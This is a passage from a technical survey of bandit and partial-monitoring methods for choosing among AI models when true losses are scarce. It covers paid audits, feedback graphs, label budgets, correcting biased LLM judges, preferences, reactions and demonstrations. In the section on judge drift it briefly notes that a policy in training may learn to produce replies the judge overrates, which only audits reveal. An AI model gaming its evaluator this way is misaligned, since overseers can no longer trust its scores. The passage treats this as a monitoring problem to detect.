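which depends on c and T in the same way as the calculation. The second term is the regret of Hedge, which remains even if audits are free. For two policies, c = 1 and a million rounds, the expression is about 12,000. This is the worst case, in which the policies are almost equally good. If the losses are random draws from an unchanging distribution and one policy is better by Δ, the same algorithm has regret of order max(c, 1) K ln K ln T/Δ². With Δ = 0.2, that is only about 480.

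### When checking is also a choice

Suppose instead that the doctor answers the question, so there is no risk of harm and the total loss for the round is c. Lattimore and Szepesvári analyse this game as a spam filter that may answer "don't know". If c is above 1/2, guessing is always at least as good as asking the doctor, and regret still grows as T^{2/3}. If c is positive but at most 1/2, regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

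At c = 1/4, the doctor is the best choice whenever A's advice is harmful in between a quarter and three quarters of the rounds. The cells of A and B then no longer touch. Each borders the doctor's cell, and the doctor's findings are enough for both comparisons. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) base an algorithm on this in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*. Suppose exponential weights propose using A with probability 0.4, B with 0.3 and the doctor with 0.3. Moving 0.3 from each policy to the doctor leaves A with 0.1, B with 0 and the doctor with 0.9. The expected loss from the moved probability falls from 0.3, because exactly one of the two policies is harmful in each round, to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the selector also gains information. In each round the algorithm solves an optimisation problem to find the probabilities that best combine low loss with information.

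Routers can have this structure too. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) models a service with a cheap, weak language model and a strong one that adds a loss of 1 per query. A wrong reply from the weak model adds a loss greater than 1, and users never report it. Querying the strong model reveals whether the two agree. If a wrong reply adds a loss of 5, the weak model is the better choice when it errs on fewer than 20 percent of prompts, and otherwise the strong model is. The game is easy because the strong model can be the better choice and also provides feedback on the weak one. The paper assumes that the strong model's reply is correct, so an error that both models make counts as a success.

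*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple algorithm that shows why such games allow √T regret. The revealing action reveals both losses, and the blind action reveals nothing.

1. While using the blind action, the selector starts a probe in each round with a small probability κ.
2. During a probe it uses the revealing action and adds up both losses.
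3. It ends the probe as soon as the revealing action is no longer ahead since the probe began.

A completed probe, however long it lasts, loses at most 1 more than the blind action would have, so all the probes together add at most about κT to the loss. If the revealing action is better in the long run, the selector misses on average at most 1/κ rounds before it starts a probe that never ends. With κ = 1/√T, both amounts are √T. In a run of a million rounds, the selector would start a probe about once every 1,000 rounds spent on the blind action.

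### Feedback graphs

A matrix with a row for every action and a column for every outcome soon becomes unwieldy. If each of 20 candidates can succeed or fail, the matrix has about a million columns. A feedback graph is a simpler description for cases where the selector sees either a candidate's exact loss or nothing. It has one node per action, and an arrow from i to j means that choosing i reveals j's loss. An arrow from i to itself is called a self-loop. Bandit feedback has only the self-loops, and full information has every possible arrow.

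Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* that there are three regimes, up to logarithms.

- *Strongly observable:* every action has a self-loop or an arrow from each of the other actions. The regret grows as √(αT), where α is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between them.
- *Weakly observable:* every action has at least one incoming arrow, but some action fails the stronger condition. The regret grows as δ^{1/3}T^{2/3}, where δ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal all the actions that fail it.
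- *Unobservable:* some action has no incoming arrow. The regret grows in proportion to T.

If twelve candidates form three groups of four, and choosing one reveals the losses of its whole group, α is 3. The selector then faces a problem about as hard as a bandit with three candidates.

Removing one edge from the feedback graph can greatly increase regret. Suppose there are four models, users grade every reply, and choosing model D also reveals the losses of A, B and C. Then α is 3, and √(αT) is about 1,700 for a million rounds. If users stop grading A's replies, the selector sees A's loss only when it chooses D. The graph is then weakly observable with δ = 1, and the rate rises to 10,000. But a selector that sees every loss except that of the model it chose does about as well as one with full information. Its regret is at most 5√(T ln K), because choosing any other model would reveal the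 missing loss.

The algorithm behind these results, Exp3.G, modifies EXP3 by dividing each observed loss by the total probability of all the actions that would have revealed it. In weakly observable graphs, it also makes a share (δ ln K/T)^{1/3} of its picks from a smallest set of revealing actions. The audit game has three nodes (A, B and the audit), so over a million rounds this share is about 1 percent, or about 10,300 audits, the same order of magnitude as the 6,300 calculated above. *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026) gives a faster algorithm, which also needs extra exploration.

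These rates assume that changing candidates adds no loss, but replacing a deployed model takes work. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues derived the rates when each change adds 1 to the loss. Under full information the rate remains √T, but under bandit feedback it rises to T^{2/3}, because comparing two candidates requires switching between them. The rate remains √T exactly when every pair of candidates includes one that, when chosen, reveals the losses of both. A training run that audits every round meets this condition, while a router that sees only the chosen model's loss does not.

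Learning separately for each of M input types raises the rate for strongly observable graphs to √(αMT). *Nearly Tight Bounds for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Graphical Feedback* (Huang and Huang, 2025) removes the factor M when each choice also reveals what the losses would have been on every other type, provided that the types are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. No algorithm can achieve this if an adversary picks the types. Some auctions reveal these losses, because a bidder can calculate what a bid would have earned at any valuation. Language models rarely do, because how well a model answers a coding prompt reveals little about how well it would answer a legal one.

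### Linear partial monitoring

A finite list of outcomes describes harm poorly because harm comes in degrees. Linear partial monitoring replaces the outcome with a hidden vector ℓ of d numbers. Each action a has a known vector ψₐ and a known matrix Mₐ. Its loss is ψₐᵀℓ, and its signal is Mₐᵀℓ. The selector can compare actions a and b if ψₐ − ψ_b is a linear combination of the columns of the available matrices.

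In the medical example, let ℓ have three entries: the users' dissatisfaction (the same under both policies), the harm from A and the harm from B. The losses then correspond to ψ_A = (1, 1, 0) and ψ_B = (1, 0, 1), and the user reactions to (1, 0, 0). The difference ψ_A − ψ_B = (0, 1, −1) is not a multiple of (1, 0, 0), so no amount of user data can show which policy has the lower loss. An audit that measures both harms adds (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose difference is (0, 1, −1), so the selector can then compare the policies.

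*Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) proved that the same four classes exist when ℓ stays fixed and the signals are noisy. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, October 2025) extended the √T and T^{2/3} guarantees to an oblivious adversary that can change ℓ in every round. Its algorithm solves only a convex optimisation problem in each round, which is practical in many cases.

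Their bounds also depend on signal quality within a class. In one of their examples, a share ε of the signal is the chosen candidate's loss, and the rest is the average loss of all candidates. User satisfaction might behave like this if it mostly reflects the service as a whole. The game is easy for every ε above zero, but the regret is of order (1/ε)√(KT ln K), and no algorithm can do much better. For four candidates and a million rounds, this is about 2,400 at ε = 1 and 23,500 at ε = 0.1. The bound for paid audits at c = 1 gives about 18,900, again without constants. A hard game with accurate audits can therefore be preferable to an easy game with weak signals, unless the run is very long.

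The extension covers only finitely many actions and assumes that ℓ can vary in every direction. A fixed audit price violates this assumption, so the bounds do not apply exactly to finite games like the one with the doctor.

### Auditing in a changing environment

If the policies can change, the selector has to keep auditing. Suppose it uses all 6,300 audits at the start, finds that A is safer and chooses A from then on. If an update then makes A harmful and B safe, user satisfaction stays the same, and the selector can incur a loss of up to 1 in each remaining round without detecting it. Bandit feedback would at least reveal that A had become worse, but user satisfaction reveals neither that nor the improvement in B.

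The audit calculation extends to S changes if the selector knows when they happen. It can then start again in each of the S + 1 periods. With periods of equal length, which is the worst case, the total is

$$(S+1)\cdot 1.9\,c^{1/3}\Big(\frac{T}{S+1}\Big)^{2/3}=1.9\,c^{1/3}(S+1)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

For nine changes, a million rounds and c = 1, the formula gives 13,600 audits and a total of 40,700, about twice the total without changes. The formula is a heuristic rather than a proven result, and real systems rarely announce their changes.

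If the selector doesn't know when changes will happen, it can spread its audits evenly over the run. At one audit per 159 rounds, it detects a complete reversal within a few hundred rounds. A change that makes the current policy worse than the other by 0.1 takes about 100 audits, or 15,900 rounds, to detect and adds about 1,600 to the loss in the meantime. A difference of 0.0126 would take the whole run to detect and add 12,600 to the loss, the same as the possible mistake in the original calculation.

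In this game, Fixed Share gives the idea a guarantee against an oblivious adversary. The selector audits each round with probability r and updates its weights with the importance-weighted losses. If it knows the number of changes, S, but not when they occur, combining the Fixed Share bound with the audit costs gives regret of order (c(S+1))^{1/3}T^{2/3}, up to a logarithmic factor. For the example with nine changes, the best r is about 4 percent and the bound is about 115,000, nearly three times the heuristic figure. This calculation assumes a price per audit. The next section covers the slightly different problem of a fixed number of audits.

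There appear to be no published bounds on switching or dynamic regret for partial monitoring in general. Bandits have been studied far more, for example by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. The closest results for partial monitoring allow temporary disturbances. *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Honda, 2024) assumes that outcomes come from a fixed distribution except for a total corruption of C. If the regret bound without corruption is R, corruption adds about (C²R)^{1/3} in hard games. With R = 1,000, a fault that lasts 500 rounds (C = 500) adds about 630. The bound still measures regret against the best single action over the whole run, so it is of little help when a permanent change makes another candidate the better choice.

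## How should a limited number of true labels be used?

Developers often have a fixed number of human labels instead of paying for each audit. For example, a developer with 1,000 labels for a training run of 100,000 rounds must decide which rounds to label and what to do in the rest, where only a judge model's score is available.

### Label-efficient prediction

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, studied a forecaster that sees the true outcome only when it asks, and may ask only m times in T rounds. They proved matching upper and lower bounds on its static regret. In the training run, one human label shows which of the K reward models judged a pair correctly, and the best achievable regret is of order

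$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{m}}.$$

A simple algorithm achieves this rate. In each round it queries a label with probability m/T. If it gets one, it divides every candidate's loss by m/T and applies the Hedge update. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged. Over m labelled rounds, Hedge has regret of about √(m ln K). The unlabelled rounds use the same weights and have the same average regret, so the total regret is T/m times as large.

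With 100,000 rounds and four reward models, total regret is about 3,700 with 1,000 labels and half that with 4,000, ignoring constants. The average regret per round, √(ln K/m), does not depend on the number of rounds, so a run ten times as long needs no more labels for the same average, provided that one candidate remains a good choice throughout.

A label is more useful if it arrives before the choice. If a person has already marked the better reply, the developer can train on that label and ignore the reward models in that round. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) bounds the regret with such labels by twice the smaller of T√(2 ln K/m) and T² ln K/m². With 1,000 labels, the first expression is smaller and the bound is about 10,500. With 4,000 labels, the second is smaller and the bound is 1,700, compared with 5,300 from the first. The mistakes the labels prevent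 then offset the noise in the loss estimates.

### Labelling the disagreements

If all four reward models prefer the same reply, labelling it does not help choose among them, because they are either all correct or all wrong. Hedge then multiplies every weight by the same factor, and normalisation cancels the change.

Let A be the combined weight of the models that prefer the first reply. Under these weights, the variance of the candidates' losses is A(1 − A), which is at most 1/4. Labelling a pair with probability q and dividing the losses by q raises this variance to about A(1 − A)/q. A selector that sets

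$$q = 4A(1-A)$$

therefore keeps the noise at 1/4, which Hedge's worst-case bound already allows for. It labels every evenly split pair, 8 percent of pairs that split 98 to 2, and no unanimous ones. In practice q needs a small minimum to limit the size of the loss estimates.

*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) tested a forecaster with a varying label probability on 225 candidates and 50,000 simulated rounds. It used far fewer labels than a forecaster that collected every one, and its regret was only slightly higher. This reduction depends on one candidate proving better than the rest. If the candidates are equally good, the weights stay spread out and most contested pairs still need a label. The rule also doesn't account for a fixed limit on the number of labels. A designer who can collect only an eighth of the labels it calls for has to divide the label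 probability q by eight, which raises the regret bound by a factor of up to about √8.

The division by q is essential because the labelled pairs are not typical. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pairs are nearly unanimous and the other 100 are evenly split. The selector labels a tenth of the nearly unanimous pairs and all of the evenly split ones.

| | Errors on nearly unanimous pairs | Errors on split pairs | True error rate | Plain average over labelled pairs |
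|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2% | 60% | 7.8% | 32.5% |
| R2 | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 28.7% |

The plain average ranks R2 first, although R1 is better. Counting each labelled error on a nearly unanimous pair ten times gives the correct error rates, 7.8 percent for R1 and 9.5 percent for R2.

Some labels should still go to random pairs. If all the reward models favour long replies, their shared mistakes occur on pairs where they all agree, which the rule never selects for labelling. If a shift makes R4 more accurate after it has lost nearly all its weight, the rule also selects very few of the pairs on which R4 alone is right.

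### A label budget in a changing environment

Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, combine a label budget with shift. The selector picks one of K candidates in each round and may look at the resulting reward in at most B of the T rounds. The expected rewards can drift by a total of V, the variation budget of Besbes and colleagues. Li and Li proved that no algorithm can have dynamic regret of a lower order than

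$$\frac{(KV)^{1/3}\,T}{B^{1/3}},$$

and they propose an algorithm, HyQue, that matches this up to logarithms without knowing V.

As with unlimited labels, the rate comes from a trade-off between noisy and stale data, but a window of w rounds now contains only about wB/T observed rewards. For four candidates, 100,000 rounds and V = 1, the regret is of order 3,400 with every reward observed, 7,400 with 10,000 observed and 15,900 with 1,000. Halving the regret takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many in a fixed environment.

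Like MASTER, HyQue runs copies of UCB over stretches of different lengths. Each copy begins with a batch of labelled rounds, then picks candidates at random in the same proportions as in that batch. For example, a candidate picked in 20 of 50 labelled rounds has a 40 percent chance of being picked in each unlabelled round. If HyQue is using its label budget more slowly than an even pace, it turns some unlabelled rounds into labelled ones. It restarts when either of two tests detects a change.

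These tests come from MASTER and, as in MASTER, their thresholds cannot be reached in a run of 100,000 rounds, so HyQue would never restart. Its proof also borrows from the MASTER analysis that Gerogiannis and colleagues dispute. The guarantee requires the label budget B to grow faster than T^{3/4}, which is about 5,600 here, so 1,000 labels are probably too few.

Li and Li offer a simpler algorithm, Rexp3B, for designers who can estimate V, and separately prove that it achieves the same rate. For V = 1 and 10,000 labels, it divides the run into batches of about 8,200 rounds. It runs EXP3 with labels for the first 820 rounds of each batch, then picks at random from the choices it made in those rounds for the rest of the batch. A change early in the unlabelled part can therefore go unnoticed for more than 7,000 rounds.

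Both algorithms assume that a label reveals only the chosen candidate's reward. In the training run, a label reveals all four losses, so ln K replaces K in the same trade-off. With 10,000 labels, this lowers the figure from 7,400 to about 5,200.

### Correcting a judge with a few audits

In the unlabelled rounds a judge model can still score every reply cheaply. Its scores may be biased, but audits can measure the bias. Write sₜ for the judge's score in round t, yₜ for the true quality and πₜ for the probability of an audit. The corrected score is

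$$\hat y_t = \begin{cases} s_t + \dfrac{y_t - s_t}{\pi_t} & \text{if the system audits round } t,\\[4pt] s_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The corrected estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, because the audited errors are scaled up to estimate the errors that nobody checked. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 replies from each of two models, and the averages are 0.80 for A and 0.76 for B. People then audit a random 1 percent of each model's replies, or 100 replies. For A, the audited errors (the human score minus the judge's score) add up to −15. Dividing by 0.01 gives an estimated total error of −1,500 over all 10,000 replies, or −0.15 per reply. For B, the audited errors add up to −2, or −0.02 per reply. The corrected averages are 0.65 for A and 0.74 for B, so B is the better model.

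If the audited errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, each correction has a standard error of 0.3/√100 = 0.03. The difference of 0.09 has a standard error of 0.042, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.007 to 0.173. The audits therefore narrowly favour B. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 1,700 audits of each model.

The judge's scores still make the estimate more precise, even though they ranked the models incorrectly. If true quality is either 0 or 1, the 100 audits alone would give an interval from −0.04 to 0.22, and matching the corrected estimate's precision without the judge would take more than twice as many audits. The benefit depends on how much the judge's error varies. In the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the judge's average bias adds nothing to the uncertainty from the audits. For example, if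 a judge overrated every reply from A by exactly 0.15, one audit would be enough to correct the error.

An erratic judge can make the estimate worse than using the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the audited data. This can still fail with very few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a tool that requires at least 15 labels before it reports a result. The paper also reports that standard tests on uncorrected judge scores produce false positives.

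*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results. A selector violates this assumption. If it drops a model after an unlucky streak, the model's plain average stays too low. Dividing by the actual sampling probabilities removes the bias, but the simple confidence interval above may no longer hold.

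Concentrating audits on difficult replies helps less here than it does for reward models. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes methods that choose which items to label based on uncertainty, including one that uses a language model's own stated confidence. But according to Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, Sfyraki and Wang proved that when estimating an average, such sampling is no better in the long run than auditing at a fixed rate. When reward models vote unanimously, a label cannot separate them, but a judge can be confident and still wrong.

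### Surrogate rewards inside a bandit

Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, built a similar correction into UCB. Their selector observes the true reward of each candidate it picks, along with a machine-generated surrogate. It also has a pool of surrogates from before launch, when nobody measured true rewards. It estimates a candidate's average reward as

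$$\bar R - \lambda\,\big(\bar S_{\text{live}} - \bar S_{\text{pool}}\big),$$

where R̄ is the average true reward, the two S̄ are average surrogates and λ is a regression coefficient.

Suppose a model has averaged 0.60 on 50 live prompts. The surrogate averages 0.70 on those prompts and 0.76 on the pool, which suggests that the live prompts were harder than usual. With λ = 0.8, the estimate rises to 0.60 + 0.8 × (0.76 − 0.70) = 0.648. If the surrogate overrates everything by 0.3, the bias cancels and the estimate stays the same. A surrogate can help even if it predicts only the difficulty of a prompt and gives every model the same score.

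With a large pool, the surrogate multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is its correlation with the true reward. At ρ = 0.8, 36 true rewards with the surrogate give the same precision as 100 without it. If a candidate is 0.1 worse than the best and rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, the main term of the regret bound over 100,000 rounds is 22 without a useful surrogate, 17 at ρ = 0.5 and 8.6 at ρ = 0.8. Ji and colleagues proved that no algorithm that performs acceptably in every such environment can improve on this term. The proof assumes normally distributed rewards, but the method also had consistently lower regret than UCB in tests on language-model selection and video recommendation.

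Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, use surrogates to learn about the models the router did not pick. Before launch, they train a small neural network on benchmark results. Each round then has four steps.

1. The router picks a model for the prompt and observes its reward.
2. From the prompt and that reward, the network predicts how the other models would have done.
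3. The router keeps some of these predictions and subtracts each model's estimated average error.
4. It updates its estimates of all the models concerned.

The simpler version, CABS-C, fits one regression to the true and surrogate rewards together. With m accurate surrogates per round, the effective number of models in its regret bound falls from K to K/(m + 1). Poor surrogates worsen the router's only estimate, so CABS-D runs CABS-C alongside a selector that uses only true rewards, and weights the two by their estimated losses. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret bound is the smaller of the two selectors' bounds.

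The tests used three benchmarks with 11 to 18 models. The table shows average utility, which is accuracy minus a penalty for cost, with the penalty set low. The last row is a reference method that is given every model's reward.

| Method (linear versions) | RouterBench | SPROUT | Open LLM Leaderboard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 0.628 | 0.758 | 0.488 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 0.651 | 0.763 | 0.502 |
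| CABS-C | 0.635 | 0.723 | 0.505 |
| CABS-D | 0.675 | 0.772 | 0.533 |
| LinUCB with full information | 0.684 | 0.796 | 0.563 |

CABS-D closed 74 percent of the gap between Thompson sampling and full information on RouterBench, 51 percent on the Leaderboard and 26 percent on SPROUT. The version in the table keeps only surrogate predictions that are unusually far from the chosen model's result. When CABS-D kept all the surrogates, its utility on RouterBench fell to 0.643, below Thompson sampling.

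Sridhar and colleagues also corrupted the surrogates on RouterBench, lowering those of the better models and raising those of the worse ones by up to 0.2, with added noise. CABS-D still had lower regret than LinUCB in every setting. Some of this advantage may not come from the surrogates, because at medium and high cost charges CABS-C did worse than LinUCB even without corruption. The added bias was also constant for each model, and CABS-C is designed to subtract that kind of error. Real errors depended partly on the prompt. Using the prompt to predict them reduced the squared prediction error by 5 to 13 percent compared with using a constant for each model.

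The tests give little information about scarce labels, because the router observed a "true" reward in every round. On RouterBench and SPROUT, that reward came from a language-model judge.

### When the judge's error drifts

An audit measures the error of the judge in use at the time. Suppose that, after the 100 audits of each model, an update to the judge raises A's average score from 0.80 to 0.90. Applying the old correction of −0.15 now gives A a score of 0.75, ahead of B's 0.74, although neither model has changed. Collecting more judge scores would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. If the update had raised both models' scores equally, the ranking would not have changed.

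Ji and colleagues' method fails in a similar way, because it assumes that live and pooled surrogates have the same distribution. If the judge becomes 0.07 more lenient after launch, the live prompts look easier than they are, and with λ near 1 the estimate is about 0.07 too low.

Shifts of this size are realistic. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, average scores for assistant replies rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of five criteria. A stricter prompt for the same judge lowered its helpfulness scores by 0.15.

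Li's remedy is to have the current judge rescore a set of anchors, which are fixed replies with human labels, at regular intervals. Because the replies and labels are fixed, only a change in the judge can move the average gap between its scores and the labels. The monitor treats each new score as a bet that the gap has moved, and raises an alarm when its winnings pass a threshold. If the judge has not changed, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 10 percent. A standard test repeated after every observation raised false alarms in 75 percent of runs without any change.

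With 200 anchors, one of them re-scored after every five new items, the monitor detected the new Gemini judge in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors, one re-scored after every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Anchors suit a small label budget because the same 200 labels are reused throughout the run.

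Anchors cannot detect the judge's errors on new kinds of replies. As a policy in training changes, it may learn to write replies that the judge overrates, while the judge's scores on the old anchors stay the same. Only audits of current replies can reveal this. If the system audits one round in 100 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes about 16 audits, or 1,600 rounds, before a shift of 0.15 in the judge's average error equals two standard errors.

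## Can preferences, reactions or demonstrations replace loss scores?

The methods for correcting a judge need at least a few true labels. Some systems get none, or get them months late, but have other evidence, such as users' choices between two replies, their reactions to a single reply, good replies written by experts, or the results of another system's choices. Such evidence can replace loss scores if an assumption ties it to the loss. The assumption differs for each kind of evidence, and the evidence alone rarely shows whether it holds.

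### Pairwise preferences

In a dueling bandit, the selector picks two candidates per round and observes only which one the user preferred. A router would have to send the prompt to two models and show both replies, at twice the cost. If candidate i beats candidate j with probability P(i, j), the gap between them is P(i, j) − 1/2. Most of the theory assumes a Condorcet winner, a candidate that wins at least half the time against every other. A round's regret is the average of the Condorcet winner's gaps over the two candidates picked. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and C 70 percent, showing B and C adds (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15 to the regret. A round adds no regret only if the selector picks A twice.

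This regret counts preferences, so it equals a loss only if users prefer the reply that serves them better. (A later section describes a developer that user ratings misled.)

With fixed preferences, the best achievable regret is of order √(KT), the same as for ordinary bandits. Under shift, preferences can be much less informative than losses. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, asked whether a selector using preferences can achieve dynamic regret of order √(K(L+1)T) without knowing L, the number of significant shifts. Suk and Kpotufe had already obtained this rate for ordinary bandits. In both papers, a shift is significant once every candidate has built up substantial regret, which Suk and Agarwal define as at least √(Kn) over some stretch of n rounds.

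Preferences cannot, in general, replace loss scores. In one counterexample, a coin flip decides which of two kinds of user arrives each round.

| Pair | First kind of user | Second kind of user |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | always prefers A | always prefers C |
| A and B | prefers A slightly more than half the time | prefers B slightly more than half the time |
| B and C | prefers B slightly more than half the time | prefers C slightly more than half the time |

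B is always almost as good as the winner, so no significant shift ever occurs. A and C each trail the winner by 0.5 in half the rounds, or 0.25 on average. But over both kinds of user, preferences split 50–50 for each of the three pairs, and the data would look the same if A or C were the safe candidate instead. Suk and Agarwal proved that every algorithm can have regret of at least T/8 in such environments, or 1,250 over 10,000 rounds. Losses would quickly identify B as the safe candidate, because A and C would average 0.25 more loss than the winner, while B would average almost the same loss as the winner.

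Two conditions together rule out such cases. In every round there must be a ranking of the candidates such that, whenever i ranks above j and j above k,

$$\max\{\text{gap}(i,j),\,\text{gap}(j,k)\}\;\le\;\text{gap}(i,k)\;\le\;\text{gap}(i,j)+\text{gap}(j,k).$$

The left inequality is called strong stochastic transitivity, and the right one is called the stochastic triangle inequality. The example breaks the right one because the gap from A to C is 0.5, even though the gaps from A to B and from B to C are tiny. A similar example that breaks only the left one is just as hopeless.

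When both conditions hold, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm, METASWIFT, achieves the desired rate up to a factor of log³T. It keeps one candidate as the reference and compares it in each round with another chosen at random from those still in contention. A candidate that beats the reference by a clear margin over some stretch of rounds becomes the new reference, and one that clearly loses drops out. The algorithm retests dropped candidates at random times and restarts when none is left. It cannot directly measure the current winner's lead over the other candidates, but the two inequalities let it bound that lead through the reference. The factor log³T is large. With a constant of 1 and four candidates, the bound exceeds the highest possible regret, T/2, in any run shorter than about 1.4 billion rounds.

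The Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption in reward-model training, satisfies both inequalities. A mixed population may violate them even if each person fits the model. Suppose a third of users rank the candidates A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, all with strong preferences. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about two thirds of the time, so there is no Condorcet winner and this regret is undefined.

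### Reactions whose meaning is unknown

A user's reply to a chatbot gives evidence of whether the answer was good, but "thanks a lot" can express satisfaction or sarcasm. In interaction-grounded learning, the selector receives a prompt x, picks an action a and then receives a reaction y, which may be text or an image. The selector never observes the reward, which is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one.

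Xie and colleagues, who introduced this setting in 2021, assumed that the reaction depends only on the reward, so all users express satisfaction in the same way. *Provably Efficient Interaction-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the reaction depend on the prompt and the user as well. For a given prompt, user and reward, the reaction must not depend on which action the selector took. One user may say "thanks" when pleased and another when annoyed, but neither may react differently to two equally good answers because different models wrote them. The analysis also requires that the prompt, the user and the reaction together determine the reward exactly.

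The selector starts by picking actions uniformly at random. It then trains a model to guess, from the context and the reaction, which action it took. If f(x, a) is the chance that action a is good for prompt x, the correct guess has the probabilities

$$P(a\mid x,y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{f(x,a)}{\sum_b f(x,b)} & \text{if the reaction means "good",}\\[10pt] \dfrac{1-f(x,a)}{K-\sum_b f(x,b)} & \text{if it means "bad".}\end{cases}$$

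If exactly one of five language models answers a prompt well, a favourable reaction shows for certain which model answered, while an unfavourable one leaves four equally likely models. The selector can therefore recognise favourable reactions by how well they reveal which model answered, without knowing what the words mean.

This reasoning works only if good answers are in the minority. The theorem requires the chances f(x, a) to add up to less than K/2 for every prompt, and the best action to be good often enough to stand out. If four of the five models answer well, only a complaint identifies the model with certainty. The algorithm would then mistake the complaint for praise and learn to prefer the one model that failed. A router that chooses among strong models will often have this problem, because most of them answer easy prompts correctly.

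Earlier work used a hard threshold to turn the guess into a reward, so a small error in the trained model could flip the result. Zhang and colleagues instead let the estimated reward rise gradually from 0 to 1. If the probabilities are accurate, this estimate never exceeds the true reward and equals it for the best action.

The first of two algorithms explores by picking actions uniformly at random for a while, learns a policy from the estimated rewards and then keeps it. The second starts the same way but continues learning afterwards, and it chooses an action less often the lower its estimated reward. Both have regret of order T^{2/3}, the rate for hard games in partial monitoring.

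In one test, the algorithms classified images of handwritten digits. A correct guess produced a picture of the next digit and a wrong guess a picture of the previous one, so the same picture could follow either a correct or a wrong guess. After 60,000 rounds without any true labels, the second algorithm classified 90.3 percent of new images correctly and the first 75.9 percent. With the hard threshold, the figures were 89.4 and 72.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a clear gain for the gradual estimate, but they ran each method only four times, with standard deviations of up to 4.9 percentage points.

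A second test used 20,000 questions, each with one answer from a large language model and four from a much smaller one. The selector learned from text reactions alone to choose good answers. The large model also wrote the reactions and was instructed to sound satisfied or dissatisfied, so the reactions were probably clearer than those of real users. The guarantee assumes that contexts come from a fixed distribution. Both algorithms also stop updating how they interpret reactions after the initial exploration, so they would not adjust if users began to express themselves differently.

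### Demonstrations

Experts sometimes provide good answers without grading the system's own. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a system that answers a prompt and then sees an expert's answer to it. The two answers may differ completely and both be correct, so the system never learns whether its own was right. The paper assumes that the true reward function belongs to a known finite set, such as a set of reward models.

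In the simplest version, every reward function rates each answer as correct or wrong, and the expert is always correct. All reward functions start with weight 1, and each round has three steps.

1. The system gives the answer that has the most weight behind it, counting every reward function that calls it correct.
2. The expert's answer arrives. Any reward function that calls it wrong drops to weight 0.
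3. Among the rest, the weight doubles for every reward function that calls the system's own answer wrong.

Suppose there are four reward models and two possible answers, p and q. R1 and R2 accept only p, R3 accepts only q, and R4 accepts both. The system answers p, which is accepted by models with a total weight of 3, against 2 for q. If the expert then answers q, the weights of R1 and R2 drop to 0, R3's rises to 2 and R4's stays at 1.

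Step 3 is needed, even though p might have been correct, because of lenient reward functions like R4. A reward function that accepts every answer never rejects an expert's answer, so demonstrations alone cannot eliminate it, and a system that relies on it may give any answer. Without the doubling, a majority vote among the survivors from a set of 1,000 reward functions can make almost 500 mistakes.

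With the doubling, the system makes at most log₂ N mistakes for N reward functions, however long the run. The answer p had at least as much weight behind it as q, so the reward functions that accept only p lose at least as much weight as those that accept only q gain. The total weight therefore never rises above N. The true reward function's weight never drops to 0 and doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed N. With four reward functions the system makes at most two mistakes, and with 1,000 it makes at most nine.

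Experts also make mistakes, and rewards can be partial. A softer version then multiplies the weight of each reward function r by

$$(1+\gamma)^{\,r^*-r(\text{system})}\,(1-\gamma)^{\,r^*-r(\text{expert})},$$

where r* is the highest reward that r gives to any answer to this prompt. If the expert's total shortfall from the best possible answers is D, the system's is at most (1 + 2γ)D + (log₂ N)/γ for γ up to 1/2. With four reward models and D = 50, the best γ is about 0.14, and the system falls short by at most 78.

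The method also works on a fixed collection of demonstrations for randomly drawn prompts. To come within ε of a perfect expert's average reward, it needs on the order of (log N)/ε demonstrations. With an imperfect expert, this can rise to (log N)/ε². For 1,000 reward functions, ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the theorem's constants give about 2,200 demonstrations from a perfect expert.

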